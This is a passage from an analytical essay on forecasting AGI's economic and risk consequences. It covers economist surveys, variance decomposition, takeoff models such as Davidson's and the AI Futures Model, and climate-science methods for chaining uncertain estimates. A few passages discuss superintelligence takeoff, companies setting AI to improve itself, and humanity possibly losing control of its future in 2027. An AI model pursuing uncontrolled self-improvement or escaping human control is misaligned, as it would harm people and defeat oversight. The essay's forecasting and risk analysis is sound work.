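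Cunningham responded to the survey in April 2026 in a draft essay, *Taking AGI Literally* (Cunningham, 2026). He defines AGI as AI that can do every task any human can do, including physical work through a robot, and considers the rapid scenario close to that. If so, the economists' modest growth forecasts are hard to explain. Cunningham imagines AI equivalent to 100 million American workers, doubling every year, so that the total supply of labour soon roughly doubles every year too. In a standard model where labour earns two thirds of income, doubling the labour supply raises output by 59% even with no new capital (2^(2/3) ≈ 1.59). The draft puts the increase at only a third, which makes its argument look weaker than it is.

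Slow adoption, the economists' most common reason for caution, might not prevent this. Suppose the economy closes only 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output each year. If potential output doubles annually, it is 32 times its original level after five years, and 3.5% of the gap is then larger than the entire original economy. The argument depends on potential output continuing to double. Cunningham accepts that limits on land, energy and minerals would eventually stop the doubling, and some of the surveyed economists expect energy and chips to become scarce much sooner.

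Some defended the modest forecasts by saying that AGI might either raise or lower GDP. Cunningham objects that anyone who believed this should have given a much wider interval that extended lower. But the economists' typical 10th percentile for growth to 2030 was slightly higher in the rapid scenario (1.2%) than overall (1.0%).

The remaining dispute is largely about the tasks that AI can't do. In the rapid scenario AI surpasses people at most tasks, while AGI by Cunningham's definition can do all of them. If a few human tasks slow down everything else, growth could stay modest in the rapid scenario but explode under Cunningham's definition. Cunningham says that any such bottleneck means AGI has not arrived, which makes the dispute about AI. But people who agree on exactly which tasks are left could still disagree about how much those tasks slow the economy, which is a question of economics.

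### Weaknesses in the estimate

The survey's results for 2050 are much less informative about AI progress than its results for 2030, because the scenarios stop in 2030. Two people who choose the same scenario could expect very different progress over the following twenty years, and the calculation counts all of that difference as variance within the scenario. One superforecaster who took part described the problem in Bayesian Investor's *FRI’s Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026). This respondent gave rapid progress a 49% chance and forecast growth of 32% a year between 2030 and 2050, but expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s after either moderate or rapid progress. Learning which of the two had happened by 2030 would therefore change the respondent's forecast for 2050 very little, even though that forecast depended almost entirely on AI.

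The same respondent doubts that anyone can separate AI's abilities from its adoption more than about ten years ahead. AI that can set up and run companies would not depend on existing firms adopting it. If that is right, disagreement about adoption is partly disagreement about AI's abilities, and the survey's division between the two does not hold.

Respondents may also have interpreted the 2030 scenarios differently. Each scenario combines software, research, creative work and robotics, and respondents had to choose the best overall match. Someone who imagined excellent software and clumsy robots would forecast a different economy from someone who imagined both advancing together. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that such differences would exaggerate disagreement about economics. They think the effect is small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the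 same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Bayesian Investor agrees that differences over 2030 were probably minor.

The two-way comparison also understates the effect of AI progress, because the researchers combined slow and moderate progress and so counted the difference between them as variance within a scenario. Treating the economists' median growth forecasts of 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3% as the means of three separate scenarios raises the share of variance between scenarios from 5% to about 8.5%. This correction is rough, but it suggests that combining the two categories matters less than the size of the effects economists expect.

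Some answers did not fit the method because they implied a negative variance. Suppose a person gives rapid progress a 50% chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points in that scenario and 2 points overall. Rapid progress alone contributes 0.5 × 9, or 4.5, to a total variance of only 4, which leaves a negative variance for slow and moderate progress. The researchers dropped such answers. For economists, they reported the proportion as 11% to 21% in the text, depending on the question, but as 6% to 16% in the table.

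Inconsistencies of this kind are more likely among people who give rapid progress a high probability, so dropping their answers may make AI progress look less important. For GDP growth to 2030, the published variances imply that the economists who remained in the calculation gave rapid progress an average probability of about 13%, compared with 14% for all 69. The bias appears to be small for that question, but it could be larger for the general public, up to 42% of whose answers were dropped.

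The method is least reliable for extreme outcomes. If annual growth had a 2% chance of being 30% and was otherwise 2%, its variance would be about 15, nearly seven times the economists' total. But a 2% chance is too small to show up in a forecaster's 90th percentile, and a normal curve fitted to the percentiles would give it almost no weight. The researchers also counted any growth above 10% as 10% to keep a few outliers from dominating the results, which was reasonable for describing typical opinion but removed much of the difference between strong and explosive growth. Variance also does not distinguish very high growth from very low growth, although some respondents mentioned war, social collapse and existential risk from AI as possible causes of low growth.

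The respondents may not represent their professions. The researchers contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts, and 147 completed the survey. Bayesian Investor suspects that AI company employees who expected the greatest changes were too busy to spend eight hours on it. Karger and colleagues think the survey website may also have kept forecasts too close to past growth rates by displaying historical data prominently.

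A larger and better sample would still measure only what people believe. If all economists wrongly expected AI to have little effect, the calculation would attribute little variance to AI progress, even if that progress turned out to be important. Beliefs can also change quickly. In February 2026, the median economist in a related survey of a different panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the 10% median in the main survey. Forecasts of growth after rapid progress hardly differed between the surveys, at 3.0% and 3.3% a year to 2030.

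By July, nearly 2,000 people, including the economists Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen, had signed a statement that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) prints it in full. The statement says only that this "could" happen, so a signatory might still think it unlikely.

Modellers can avoid relying on surveys by running an economic model many times with different input values and checking which inputs best predict the results. RAND's *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential* did this for the difference in growth between an economy with AI agents in its research workforce and one that uses AI only as a tool. The best predictors were the rate at which computing power converts into AI agents and the share of investment that goes into computing. The first is mostly a fact about AI and the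 second mostly an economic choice, so the result favours neither side of the dispute. The ranking also depends on which inputs and ranges the modellers chose.

### How the share depends on the size of the effect

With two scenarios, the variance between them has a simple formula, where p is the probability of rapid progress and d is the amount it adds to mean growth:

variance between scenarios = p × (1 − p) × d²

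The economists' figures imply that d is about 1 percentage point. With p at 14%, the variance between scenarios is 0.14 × 0.86 × 1², or about 0.12, compared with 2.12 within them. Even if the probability of rapid progress were 50%, where p × (1 − p) is largest, only about 8% of the variance would lie between scenarios. AI progress adds little uncertainty to these forecasts because the economists expect it to make little difference to growth.

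Because the formula squares d, a larger effect changes the result a lot. The 32% gain in GDP in the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues is about 5.7 percentage points of extra growth a year over five years (1.057⁵ ≈ 1.32). The table is an illustration that changes only the effect of rapid progress and keeps the economists' 14% probability and their variance within scenarios.

| Extra annual growth from rapid progress | Share of variance between scenarios |
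|---|---|
| 1 point | 5% |
| 2 points | 19% |
| 4 points | 48% |
| 5.7 points | 65% |
| 10 points | 85% |

For an economist who expected the extreme scenario's growth after rapid progress, AI progress would therefore account for about two thirds of the uncertainty, instead of a twentieth. Korinek and colleagues consider that scenario well beyond mainstream estimates of AI's effect on productivity and closer to the literature on AGI. The economists surveyed would probably consider it too extreme for a central forecast.

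A forecaster who expected such a large average effect would probably also be less sure of it, which would lower the share again. If the standard deviation of growth in the rapid scenario rose from about 2 points to 6, the share would fall from 65% to 37%.

Whether rapid AI progress happens could be the largest source of uncertainty in economists' forecasts, at 65% of total variance, even if they agreed fairly closely on its probability. In the survey, most of the variance between scenarios comes from each economist being unsure which scenario will happen, and only about 6% comes from differences between their probabilities. If that proportion stayed the same in the illustration, disagreement about AI progress would account for about 4% of total variance, less than the 6% from disagreement within scenarios.

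## When the arrival date and its consequences share causes

In the three-date example, AGI added either 2% or 15% a year to output, and the two rates were equally likely for every arrival date. That assumption would be wrong if whatever brings AGI early also makes its effects larger, because a forecaster who learned that AGI would arrive in 2028 should then expect them to be larger. Two uncertain quantities are dependent if learning one changes the probabilities of the other, and independent otherwise.

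Suppose, again with invented figures, that the 15% rate is 80% likely if AGI arrives in 2028, 50% likely if it arrives in 2034 and 20% likely if it arrives in 2045. The rate is still 50% likely overall (0.3 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% + 0.3 × 20%), and the probabilities of the dates are unchanged. A forecaster who charted the dates and the yearly gains separately would therefore publish the same two charts as before.

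| Arrival | Probability | Chance of the 15% rate | Mean output in 2040 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0.3 | 80% | 5.09 | 3.65 |
| 2034 | 0.4 | 50% | 1.79 | 0.44 |
| 2045 | 0.3 | 20% | 1.00 | 0 |

Mean output rises from 2.12 to 2.55 times the no-AGI path, and total variance rises from 3.02 to 4.16. Differences between arrival dates account for 69% of the variance, up from 37%, because the date now helps predict the yearly gain as well as the number of years. The chance of the most extreme case, in which AGI arrives in 2028 and output reaches six times the no-AGI path, rises from 15% to 24%.

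Dependence can also narrow the range. If the 15% rate is 20% likely when AGI arrives in 2028 and 80% likely when it arrives in 2045, large gains mostly come too late to affect 2040. Total variance is then only 1.51, and the arrival date accounts for 16% of it.

The law of total probability still holds when AGI's arrival date and effects are statistically dependent, because it uses a separate conditional forecast for each date. It is a mistake to use the same forecast of the effects for every date.

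### Early arrival and fast takeoff

Much of the debate about how AGI's arrival date and its consequences are linked concerns takeoff, the period between AI that automates coding or AI research and superintelligence, which is AI far beyond human ability. If AGI is easy to build, researchers will probably build it sooner, and they may find the next improvements easy too. Ajeya Cotra briefly makes a version of this point on the blog Planned Obsolescence, writing that anyone who expects a slower takeoff should probably also expect to wait longer for AI that fully automates science.

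Computing power might reverse the relationship between arrival date and takeoff speed. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo suspects that a takeoff that starts late would be extremely fast, because companies would have accumulated vast computing power by then and the first methods to reach the threshold would use it inefficiently. The paper's model gives the opposite result.

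Comparing forecasters with each other is a poor way to learn how AGI's arrival date relates to the speed of takeoff. Cotra observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two are more likely than others to mean a milder kind of AI, which makes their expected takeoff look longer than it is. Their forecasts would pair early dates with slow takeoffs even if they all believed that AGI being easy to build would make takeoff fast.

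### Davidson's model of 2023

A modeller can study the arrival date and takeoff together by simulating both from one set of assumptions, as Tom Davidson did in a 2023 report for the American funder Open Philanthropy. He defined takeoff differently, as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. His takeoff therefore ends at roughly the level of AGI.

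The model's main quantity is "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with the quality of the algorithms. Davidson estimated how much AGI would require and how much would be enough for the 20% level. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a summary of the report, his best guess was that AGI needs 10,000 times as much as the 20% level. He was very unsure of this gap, and his distribution ran from 10 times to a billion times.

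Two feedback loops then speed up progress in the model, as Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains. Impressive demonstrations attract investment that pays for larger training runs, and AI takes over part of AI research. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* reports a Monte Carlo simulation of 10,000 runs of the model, each with inputs drawn at random from their probability distributions.

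In this model, an earlier AGI can come with a slower takeoff. Suppose AGI needs a million times today's effective compute. If the gap between the 20% level and AGI is a factor of 10,000, AI reaches the 20% level once effective compute has grown a hundredfold, and it helps with research from then on. If the gap is only a factor of 100, that help doesn't start until effective compute has grown ten thousandfold. AGI then arrives later, but takeoff is shorter because the gap is smaller.

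How the arrival date relates to takeoff length therefore depends partly on which input is uncertain. A forecaster who knew how much effective compute AGI needs, but not the size of the gap, would expect an earlier arrival to come with a longer takeoff. The compute requirement was also very uncertain. Davidson's original settings gave AGI in 2040, but the AI Futures Project reports that updating the model for faster progress since then moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

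### How the AI Futures Model links the two

Davidson did not intend the model to be accurate after AI research is fully automated. The AI Futures Project's model, published in December 2025, continues past that point. By contrast, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats coding and research judgement as one skill, so it covers the date but not takeoff.

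The AI Futures Model has three stages, all governed by the same equations. The first ends with an automated coder. The modellers extrapolate METR's measurements of the length of coding task that AI can complete, guess what length an automated coder would need to handle, and convert that into the effective compute required. The simulation then calculates when a leading company will reach that level. It allows for slower growth in chips and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling of task length comes more easily than the last.

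In the second stage, AI acquires "research taste", the ability to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from the results. An automated coder lets a company code its experiments much faster, but the experiments still need computing power, so better coding helps less and less. Progress depends increasingly on how good AI's taste is when the stage begins and how quickly it improves. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and the company no longer needs human researchers.

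In the third stage AI improves itself. Better taste yields more progress from each experiment, which produces AI with better taste still, but new ideas also become harder to find. The outcome depends on two numbers. The first, m, is how many times the value of AI's research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. The second, β, is how many times the effort needed for a given percentage improvement doubles over the same interval. If only taste improves, each doubling of the speed of research takes b times as long as the one before:

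b = 2^(β/m − 1)

With the model's median values, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315. Effective compute must double about four times (1/0.248) to double the speed of research. Over those four doublings, research becomes about 2.4 times as hard but only twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 1.2 times as long. In 38% of simulations, b is below 1 and the doublings get faster. In 17%, it is below 0.7, roughly the value in the takeoff model behind *AI 2027*, where AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. AI can still reach superintelligence in the other simulations because companies keep adding chips, but it usually takes longer.

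Each simulation uses one set of inputs for all three stages, so it produces an arrival date and a takeoff together. With the inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, AI went from automated coder to superintelligence within a year in 26% of simulations and within three years in 43%. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out how AI would help design and make chips and automate the wider economy.

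The modellers also examined the simulations in which a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger system than an automated coder, appeared in 2027. In 35% of these, b was below the *AI 2027* value, compared with 17% of all simulations. By Bayes' theorem, simulations with feedback this strong were about twice as likely as the average simulation to produce a superhuman coder in 2027 (35/17 ≈ 2.1). Even so, about two thirds of the simulations that produced one that year had weaker feedback.

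The AI Futures Project gives two reasons for the link. Some inputs increase the effect of automation both before and after the superhuman coder arrives, so they bring the date forward and speed up takeoff. The modellers also assumed that AI that improves quickly at coding tends to improve quickly at research taste. That assumption is plausible, but to the extent that it produces the link, the simulations only reflect what the modellers already believed.

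Slower growth in computing power can also lengthen a takeoff that starts late. In comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a repost of the announcement, a reader noticed that changing an input meant for the first stage lengthened takeoff from 2.7 years to more than four. One of the modellers then delayed the automated coder to about the start of 2040 in two different ways, and takeoff lasted four years and two months both times. The modeller concluded that the starting date itself was probably responsible, because computing power in the model is growing more slowly by then.

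This does not fully answer Kokotajlo's doubt, which is about how much computing power exists, not how fast it is growing. In both tests the automated coder was late because it needed more effective compute, so companies had already used the additional computing power to reach it. If AGI were late because researchers lacked a crucial idea, they could apply all the accumulated chips as soon as they found that idea, and takeoff might then be very fast.

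### Medians, revisions and new evidence

Simulating the date and takeoff together also avoids the common error of treating the gap between two median dates as the median time between the events. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview recorded before the 2026 revisions, Lifland gave median dates of about 2032 for an automated coder and 2035 for AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Those dates are three years apart, but his median for the time between the two events was about 1.25 years.

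When the distributions have long tails, subtracting the median arrival date of one milestone from that of the next can misstate the median gap between them. In an invented example, an automated coder takes 2, 6 or 20 years to arrive, and the next milestone follows after another 1, 1 or 10 years, with every case equally likely and the two waits independent. The nine possible totals are 3, 3, 7, 7, 12, 16, 21, 21 and 30 years. The median total is 12 years and the median for the coder is 6, so subtracting them gives a gap of six years, but the median gap is one year.

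In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues updated their forecasting model to include the time a company needs to train a new AI system before it can benefit from a better algorithm, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, also thought the model too confident about early dates, and lowered its chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Halstead did this by reweighting the simulations until their dates matched the new distribution, because moving the dates alone would have broken their link with takeoff. Simulations with later dates, and the takeoffs in them, therefore counted for more.

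New evidence about the pace of AI can move both forecasts in the same way. METR's findings at Anthropic in November 2026 implied that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. Fewer than 4% of simulations had reached that speed by then, even with Kokotajlo's August inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched the evidence, the median date for AI that can replace all human AI researchers was February 2027. The dates were later when they also required progress in May to be 1.2 times the historical rate, because the speed-up had then grown more slowly than in most of the simulations they had first kept.

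Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to using this evidence to predict takeoff. METR studied the automation of AI research, but people who expect a long wait for superintelligence usually argue that once AI research is automated, further progress will depend on other things, such as collecting data in fields outside AI, so METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds. The objection is sound, and the AI Futures Project itself describes the model's conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough. AI researchers could become obsolete in 2027 without most other professions following soon afterwards.

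### A later arrival meets a different world

The arrival date can also affect the consequences because the world changes in the meantime. In the essay for Forethought, Ord compares arrival in 2028 with arrival in 2035, based on how much can happen in nine years. Nine years before the essay, there were no large language models, and since then there have been a pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine. By 2035, American export controls may have spurred Chinese chip makers for 13 years, and China may have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its largest source of chips.

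Ord distinguishes systematic changes, which forecasters can partly foresee, from "random diffusion and chaos". A forecaster can allow for systematic changes by adjusting the conditional forecast for each arrival date. Random changes add uncertainty, and if each year's changes are independent of the last, their variances add. Suppose, with invented figures, that each year of political and economic change adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point to a forecast of unemployment five years after AGI arrives. For a forecaster in 2026, the standard deviation from these changes is 1.4 points if AGI arrives in 2028 (√2), 3 points if it arrives in 2035 (√9) and 4.4 points if it arrives in 2045 (√19).

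Forecasts for a fixed year can show the opposite pattern. In the three-date example, output in 2040 has the highest variance if AGI arrives in 2028 and none if it arrives in 2045, because AGI would not yet have affected it. A treasury planning its 2040 budget would therefore face the most uncertainty if AGI arrives early, while an agency planning for the first five years of AGI might face the most if it arrives late.

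The number of years until AGI arrives is an imperfect measure of how much the world will change before then. If AGI arrives in 2028, AI will have advanced extraordinarily quickly in the two years before, which could disrupt politics and labour markets as much as nine years of slower progress would.

### Catastrophe and the year of arrival

A later arrival could make AGI safer. Ord lists kinds of work that pay off only after years, such as founding a research field or training students in AI safety. When he first met the political scientist Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their advice.

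More time could also lead to less caution. By 2035, the public may have stopped believing people who warned about AI, after so many years without the effects they described. Rival companies and countries would also have had longer to catch up with the leader, and close competition makes it harder for anyone to slow down.

How far ahead the leading company is when AGI arrives may matter more than the year it arrives. Lifland told AXRP that the *AI 2027* team tried to write an ending in which people could slow down for more than two or three months to solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, but could not find a version that seemed geopolitically realistic. On this view, a company with a year's lead in 2028 could spend longer making a dangerous system safe than a company with a month's lead in 2035.

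An early arrival may also be evidence of carelessness. If transformative AI arrives within two years, Ord would bet that a company had recklessly set AI to work on improving itself. That recklessness would then have caused both the early arrival and the danger, so the shortage of time would explain only part of the risk.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, had seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if companies built it in 2027. Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that companies were not on track to align AI capable of replacing their researchers, and that China could probably steal the method for training it. These judgements are about what would happen if such AI arrived in 2027. Mowshowitz also thinks it realistic, though unlikely, that humanity will lose control of its future during 2027. This forecast combines the chance of early arrival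 with the danger that would follow, so a low probability could mean that superintelligence in 2027 is unlikely, that it would probably be safe, or some of each.

A forecast of the risk of catastrophe for each arrival year would separate these possibilities, but it would not show whether delay reduces that risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk is 20% if AGI arrives in 2028, 10% if it arrives in 2034 and 5% if it arrives in 2045. With the usual probabilities for the dates, the overall risk is 11.5%. If extra time for safety work explains the differences, a law that delays AGI from 2028 to 2034 halves the risk.

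The same figures could arise even if the extra time did nothing to reduce the risk. Suppose the risk is 25% after a fast takeoff and 5% after a slow one, whatever the year, and that takeoff is fast in 75% of cases where AGI arrives in 2028, 25% where it arrives in 2034 and none where it arrives in 2045. The risks for the three dates are again 20%, 10% and 5%. But a law that delayed an AGI otherwise due in 2028 would not slow its takeoff, so the risk would stay at 20%. Takeoff could even become faster if companies kept accumulating chips during the delay.

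The reason for a late arrival therefore matters as much as the date. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation and not a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Somebody in that world would be wrong to conclude from the late date that superintelligence was hard to build and to expect a slow takeoff.

Since August 2026, Lifland and colleagues have forecast dates assuming that AI advances as fast as technically feasible. Their distributions therefore leave out scenarios in which regulation both delays AGI and makes it safer. Anyone using these distributions to estimate the overall risk of catastrophe would have to add those scenarios, with later dates and a separate risk estimate for each.

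## How ranges widen along a chain of estimates

Forecasting AGI's effect on unemployment takes a chain of estimates: when AGI arrives, how fast it improves, how quickly firms adopt it, which jobs it changes and how governments respond. Each estimate is uncertain and depends on the ones before it, so the range of possible outcomes seems bound to widen with each estimate. Climate researchers have worked with a similar chain for more than forty years and call this widening the "cascade of uncertainty".

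Their chain begins with greenhouse gas emissions, which depend on how societies and economies develop. A global climate model estimates how those emissions would change the world's climate, and a regional model converts that into changes in local temperature and rainfall. An impact model then estimates the effect on, for example, a river's flow or a maize harvest. Finally, a government or a water company decides how to respond. Researchers have several defensible options at each link, so three emissions scenarios, fifteen global models, four regional methods and five river models would give 900 different answers.

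According to Smith, Wilby and colleagues (2018) in *Navigating Cascades of Uncertainty*, the American climatologist Stephen Schneider first drew the cascade in 1983. *Aggregation and the Cascade of Uncertainty* (2001), part of an assessment by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, includes a diagram based on Schneider's and on a 2000 paper by the researcher Roger Jones. It cites Jones for the point that the distribution at the end of a chain may look very different from the distributions at its links. In *Robust adaptation to climate change*, Wilby and Dessai (2010) drew a pyramid that widens from future society at the top to adaptation at the bottom.

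The climate scientist Ed Hawkins redrew the pyramid with real model results in Climate Lab Book's *The cascade of uncertainty in climate projections*. The layers, which look about equal in the original, added very different amounts of uncertainty. For global temperature in 2016–2035, the choice of emissions scenario added far less uncertainty than the choice of climate model. By the end of the century, emissions tended to matter more.

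### Stacked extremes and combined probabilities

A pyramid also doesn't show how the analyst calculated its width. An analyst can multiply all the highest values and then all the lowest, or can combine the full probability distributions. The two methods give very different ranges. Suppose an outcome is the product of five independent factors, each with a 90% range from half its central value to double it. Multiplying the extremes gives a range from 1/32 to 32 times the central outcome. If the factors are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed, combining the distributions gives a 90% range from about 0.21 to 4.7 times the central outcome.

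Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the variances of independent quantities add. The sum of five quantities with equal variances therefore has a standard deviation √5 times that of each one, not five times, so the upper end of the range is 2^√5, or about 4.7, instead of 2^5, or 32. The difference grows as the chain gets longer.

| Number of factors | Top of the stacked range | Top of the combined 90% range |
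|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 32 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.0 |

The stacked range for five factors runs from 1/32 to 32, but the product exceeds 32 only about once in 8,500 cases. A planner who took this for a 90% range would greatly overestimate the uncertainty. The IPCC assessment reported that when analysts pass upper and lower limits down the chain, the range of impacts commonly becomes too wide to help anyone choose an adaptation.

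Combining distributions can mislead because it requires information that the analyst may not have. In *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, Ferson (1996) asked risk analysts to multiply a number between 0.2 and 0.4 by another between 0.3 and 0.5, with nothing else known about either. About two thirds of the 55 who replied multiplied the limits and answered that the product lies between 0.06 and 0.2. Almost a third preferred a probabilistic method, and most of them assumed that every value in each range was equally likely and that the two numbers were independent. These assumptions make products near the middle of the range more probable than products at the ends, although nothing in the question supports that. Ferson therefore defends multiplying the limits. But the limits in his question are certain, whereas a factor has a one in ten chance of falling outside its 90% range.

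Independence is also an assumption, and it can matter more than the shape of the distributions. In another of Ferson's examples, the analyst knows the exact distributions of two factors but not how they depend on each other. The chance that their product exceeds a critical level is 6.5% if they are independent, but without that assumption it could be anywhere from zero to 25%. In the five-factor illustration, a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of every pair would widen the combined range to 0.07–15. If the factors moved together perfectly, the range would be 1/32 to 32, the same as multiplying all the low ends together and all the high ends together.

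The extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues sets AI's reach, its adoption and the productivity gain per use all to high values. If each had a 10% chance of being that high, the chance of all three would be 0.1% if they were independent and 10% if they always rose together. They probably rise together to some extent, because more capable AI can do more tasks and gives firms more reason to adopt it. The scenario's probability therefore depends heavily on how strongly the three are linked, which nobody has measured.

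Even an improbable extreme is worth calculating if failure would be disastrous. Smith and colleagues write that Québec requires each dam to withstand either a flood expected once in 10,000 years or the largest flood considered possible, depending on its type. An engineer designing such a dam needs the upper limit and can ignore most of the distribution.

Around 2000, climate researchers began combining probability distributions along parts of the chain from emissions to damage. *Representing uncertainty in climate change scenarios* (New and Hulme, 2000) used Monte Carlo simulation to combine uncertainty about emissions with uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to them. A year later, the IPCC noted in its assessment that nobody had yet published a calculation covering the whole chain, from emissions to the monetary value of the damage.

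### How the largest source changes with time

Most of the uncertainty in a long chain of estimates may come from one link. Suppose four factors each have a 90% range from 1/1.2 to 1.2, and a fifth has a range from 1/4 to 4. If the factors are independent, the combined range runs from 0.24 to 4.2, which is barely wider than the fifth factor's range alone. Researchers who want to reduce the total uncertainty therefore need to know which link contributes most of it.

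In *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* (2009), Hawkins and Sutton separated the uncertainty in temperature predictions into three sources. They took predictions from 15 climate models, each run with three emissions scenarios, and fitted a smooth curve to each of the 45 results. Departures from the curves measured natural variability, the fluctuations that would occur even without human influence. Differences between models under the same scenario measured uncertainty about the climate's response, and differences between the scenarios' averages measured uncertainty about emissions. They treated the three sources as independent and added their variances to get the total. This is similar to the law of total variance, in which the total is the variance within scenarios plus the variance between them.

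For the first decade, natural variability accounted for 40% to 60% of the uncertainty in most regions. By the fourth decade, disagreement between models was the largest source almost everywhere, and it exceeded 70% near the poles. The emissions scenario contributed very little for about 30 years, but by the ninth decade it was the largest source over much of the globe.

Total uncertainty about global temperature grew the further ahead the forecast looked, but not always as fast as the predicted warming. Relative to the warming since 2000, it was smallest about 40 years ahead. Before then, natural fluctuations were large compared with the small amount of warming, and later the emissions scenarios diverged. A forecast for a few decades ahead can therefore be more useful than one for the next few years.

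In *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6* (2020), Lehner, Deser and colleagues repeated the calculation with two later generations of climate models. The table shows their shares of the uncertainty in local temperature, averaged over the globe. Natural variability makes up the remainder.

| Decade | Model generation | Emissions scenario | Climate model | Natural variability |
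|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2024 | Older (CMIP5) | 31% | 14% | 55% |
| 2015–2024 | Newer (CMIP6) | 2% | 40% | 58% |
| 2045–2054 | Older (CMIP5) | 65% | 26% | 9% |
| 2045–2054 | Newer (CMIP6) | 26% | 65% | 9% |
| 2085–2094 | Older (CMIP5) | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| 2085–2094 | Newer (CMIP6) | 54% | 45% | 1% |

In both generations of models, natural variability matters less and emissions matter more as the horizon lengthens, but the sizes of the shares are very different. The newer models differ more in how strongly the planet warms. They also use historical emissions up to 2014, whereas the older scenarios begin to separate after 2005 and so had more time to diverge by the first decade in the table. The calculation gives every scenario equal weight, although the scenarios have no assigned probabilities.

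The split also depends on the outcome being forecast. *The potential to narrow uncertainty in projections of regional precipitation change* (Hawkins and Sutton, 2011) extended the method to rainfall, which fluctuates much more than temperature. Lehner and colleagues found that natural variability still accounts for over 70% of the uncertainty about winter rain and snow near Seattle at the end of the century, so learning the path of emissions would hardly improve that forecast.

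Lehner and colleagues also tested the method. They took one climate model, ran the calculation on many simulations that differed only in their starting conditions, and treated each simulation as if it came from a different model. Disagreement between models should therefore have accounted for none of the uncertainty. The error peaked at about 10% for global temperature but reached as much as 50% for the British Isles, depending on the model. A curve fitted to a simulation can include slow natural fluctuations as well as the model's response to emissions, and these fluctuations are larger in smaller regions.

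### Chains that narrow

A link reduces relative uncertainty if its output responds only weakly to its input. If doubling a factor raises the outcome by just 10%, then a range from half to double the factor's central estimate becomes a range from 0.91 to 1.10 times the outcome's central estimate. Emissions have a similarly weak effect on temperature in the short term because the climate responds slowly, and the three scenarios that Hawkins and Sutton used give nearly identical global temperatures until about 2025. In the earlier illustration, the arrival date likewise hardly affected the share of firms using AGI by 2060.

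Errors can also offset each other. Heat stress depends on temperature and humidity, and climate models that warm the land more also tend to give it lower relative humidity. An error in one therefore partly cancels an error in the other, and heat stress can be less uncertain than it would be if the errors were independent. For two factors with equal lognormal ranges, the product is less uncertain than either factor alone if the correlation between their logarithms is below −0.5. With a correlation of −0.8, if each factor ranges from 0.5 to 2 times its central estimate, the product ranges from 0.65 to 1.55 times its own.

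Measuring a later link directly can shorten the chain. If forecasters could measure the product of the first four factors in the illustration to within a factor of two, they would no longer need to estimate the four separately, and the range for the product of all five would shrink from 0.21–4.7 to 0.38–2.7.

Climate researchers use past warming in this way. Hawkins and Sutton gave more weight to models that reproduced the warming observed up to 2000, but a model that warmed twice as much as the real world still got half the weight of a perfect one. This mild penalty helps explain why the weighting changed their results little. Lehner and colleagues report that in the newer generation of models, warming trends for 1981–2014 have a correlation of 0.79 with trends for 1981–2100, compared with 0.53 in the older generation. If the relationship is linear, knowing the true trend for the earlier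 period would cut the standard deviation of the longer trends by 39% in the newer models and 15% in the older ones. Part of the correlation is automatic, because the longer period includes the shorter one, and natural variability obscures the observed trend. Even so, weighting the models by their recent trends brought the two generations' forecasts closer together.

### Starting from the decision

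Wilby and Dessai proposed reversing the procedure to start with the impact instead of emissions. Jones had already taken a step in this direction with his suggestion, cited in the IPCC assessment, that researchers express an impact as the risk of crossing a threshold, such as the point where a reservoir can no longer supply a city.

Mearns, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in Climate Change Research*, argue for starting from the decision. Some uncertainties, such as natural variability, will never go away, and others will remain when the decision has to be made, so they consider it "a fool's errand" to wait for them to shrink. They recommend methods such as decision scaling and robust decision making. In decision scaling, the analyst begins with a plan and a definition of failure, and varies the climate in a model of the system until the plan fails. Only after that, the analyst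 uses climate projections to judge whether the conditions that cause failure are plausible. If a reservoir can lose 30% of its inflow without failing and every credible projection shows a loss below 15%, its managers don't need to know which projection is right.

Suppose a government's unemployment insurance fund can pay every claim as long as unemployment stays below 9% (an invented figure). Of the three scenarios from Korinek and colleagues, only the extreme one, with 11.9% unemployment in 2030, exceeds that limit. The treasury can therefore ignore the difference between the other two, modest and substantial progress, and focus on what would push unemployment above 9% and how early it could detect this.

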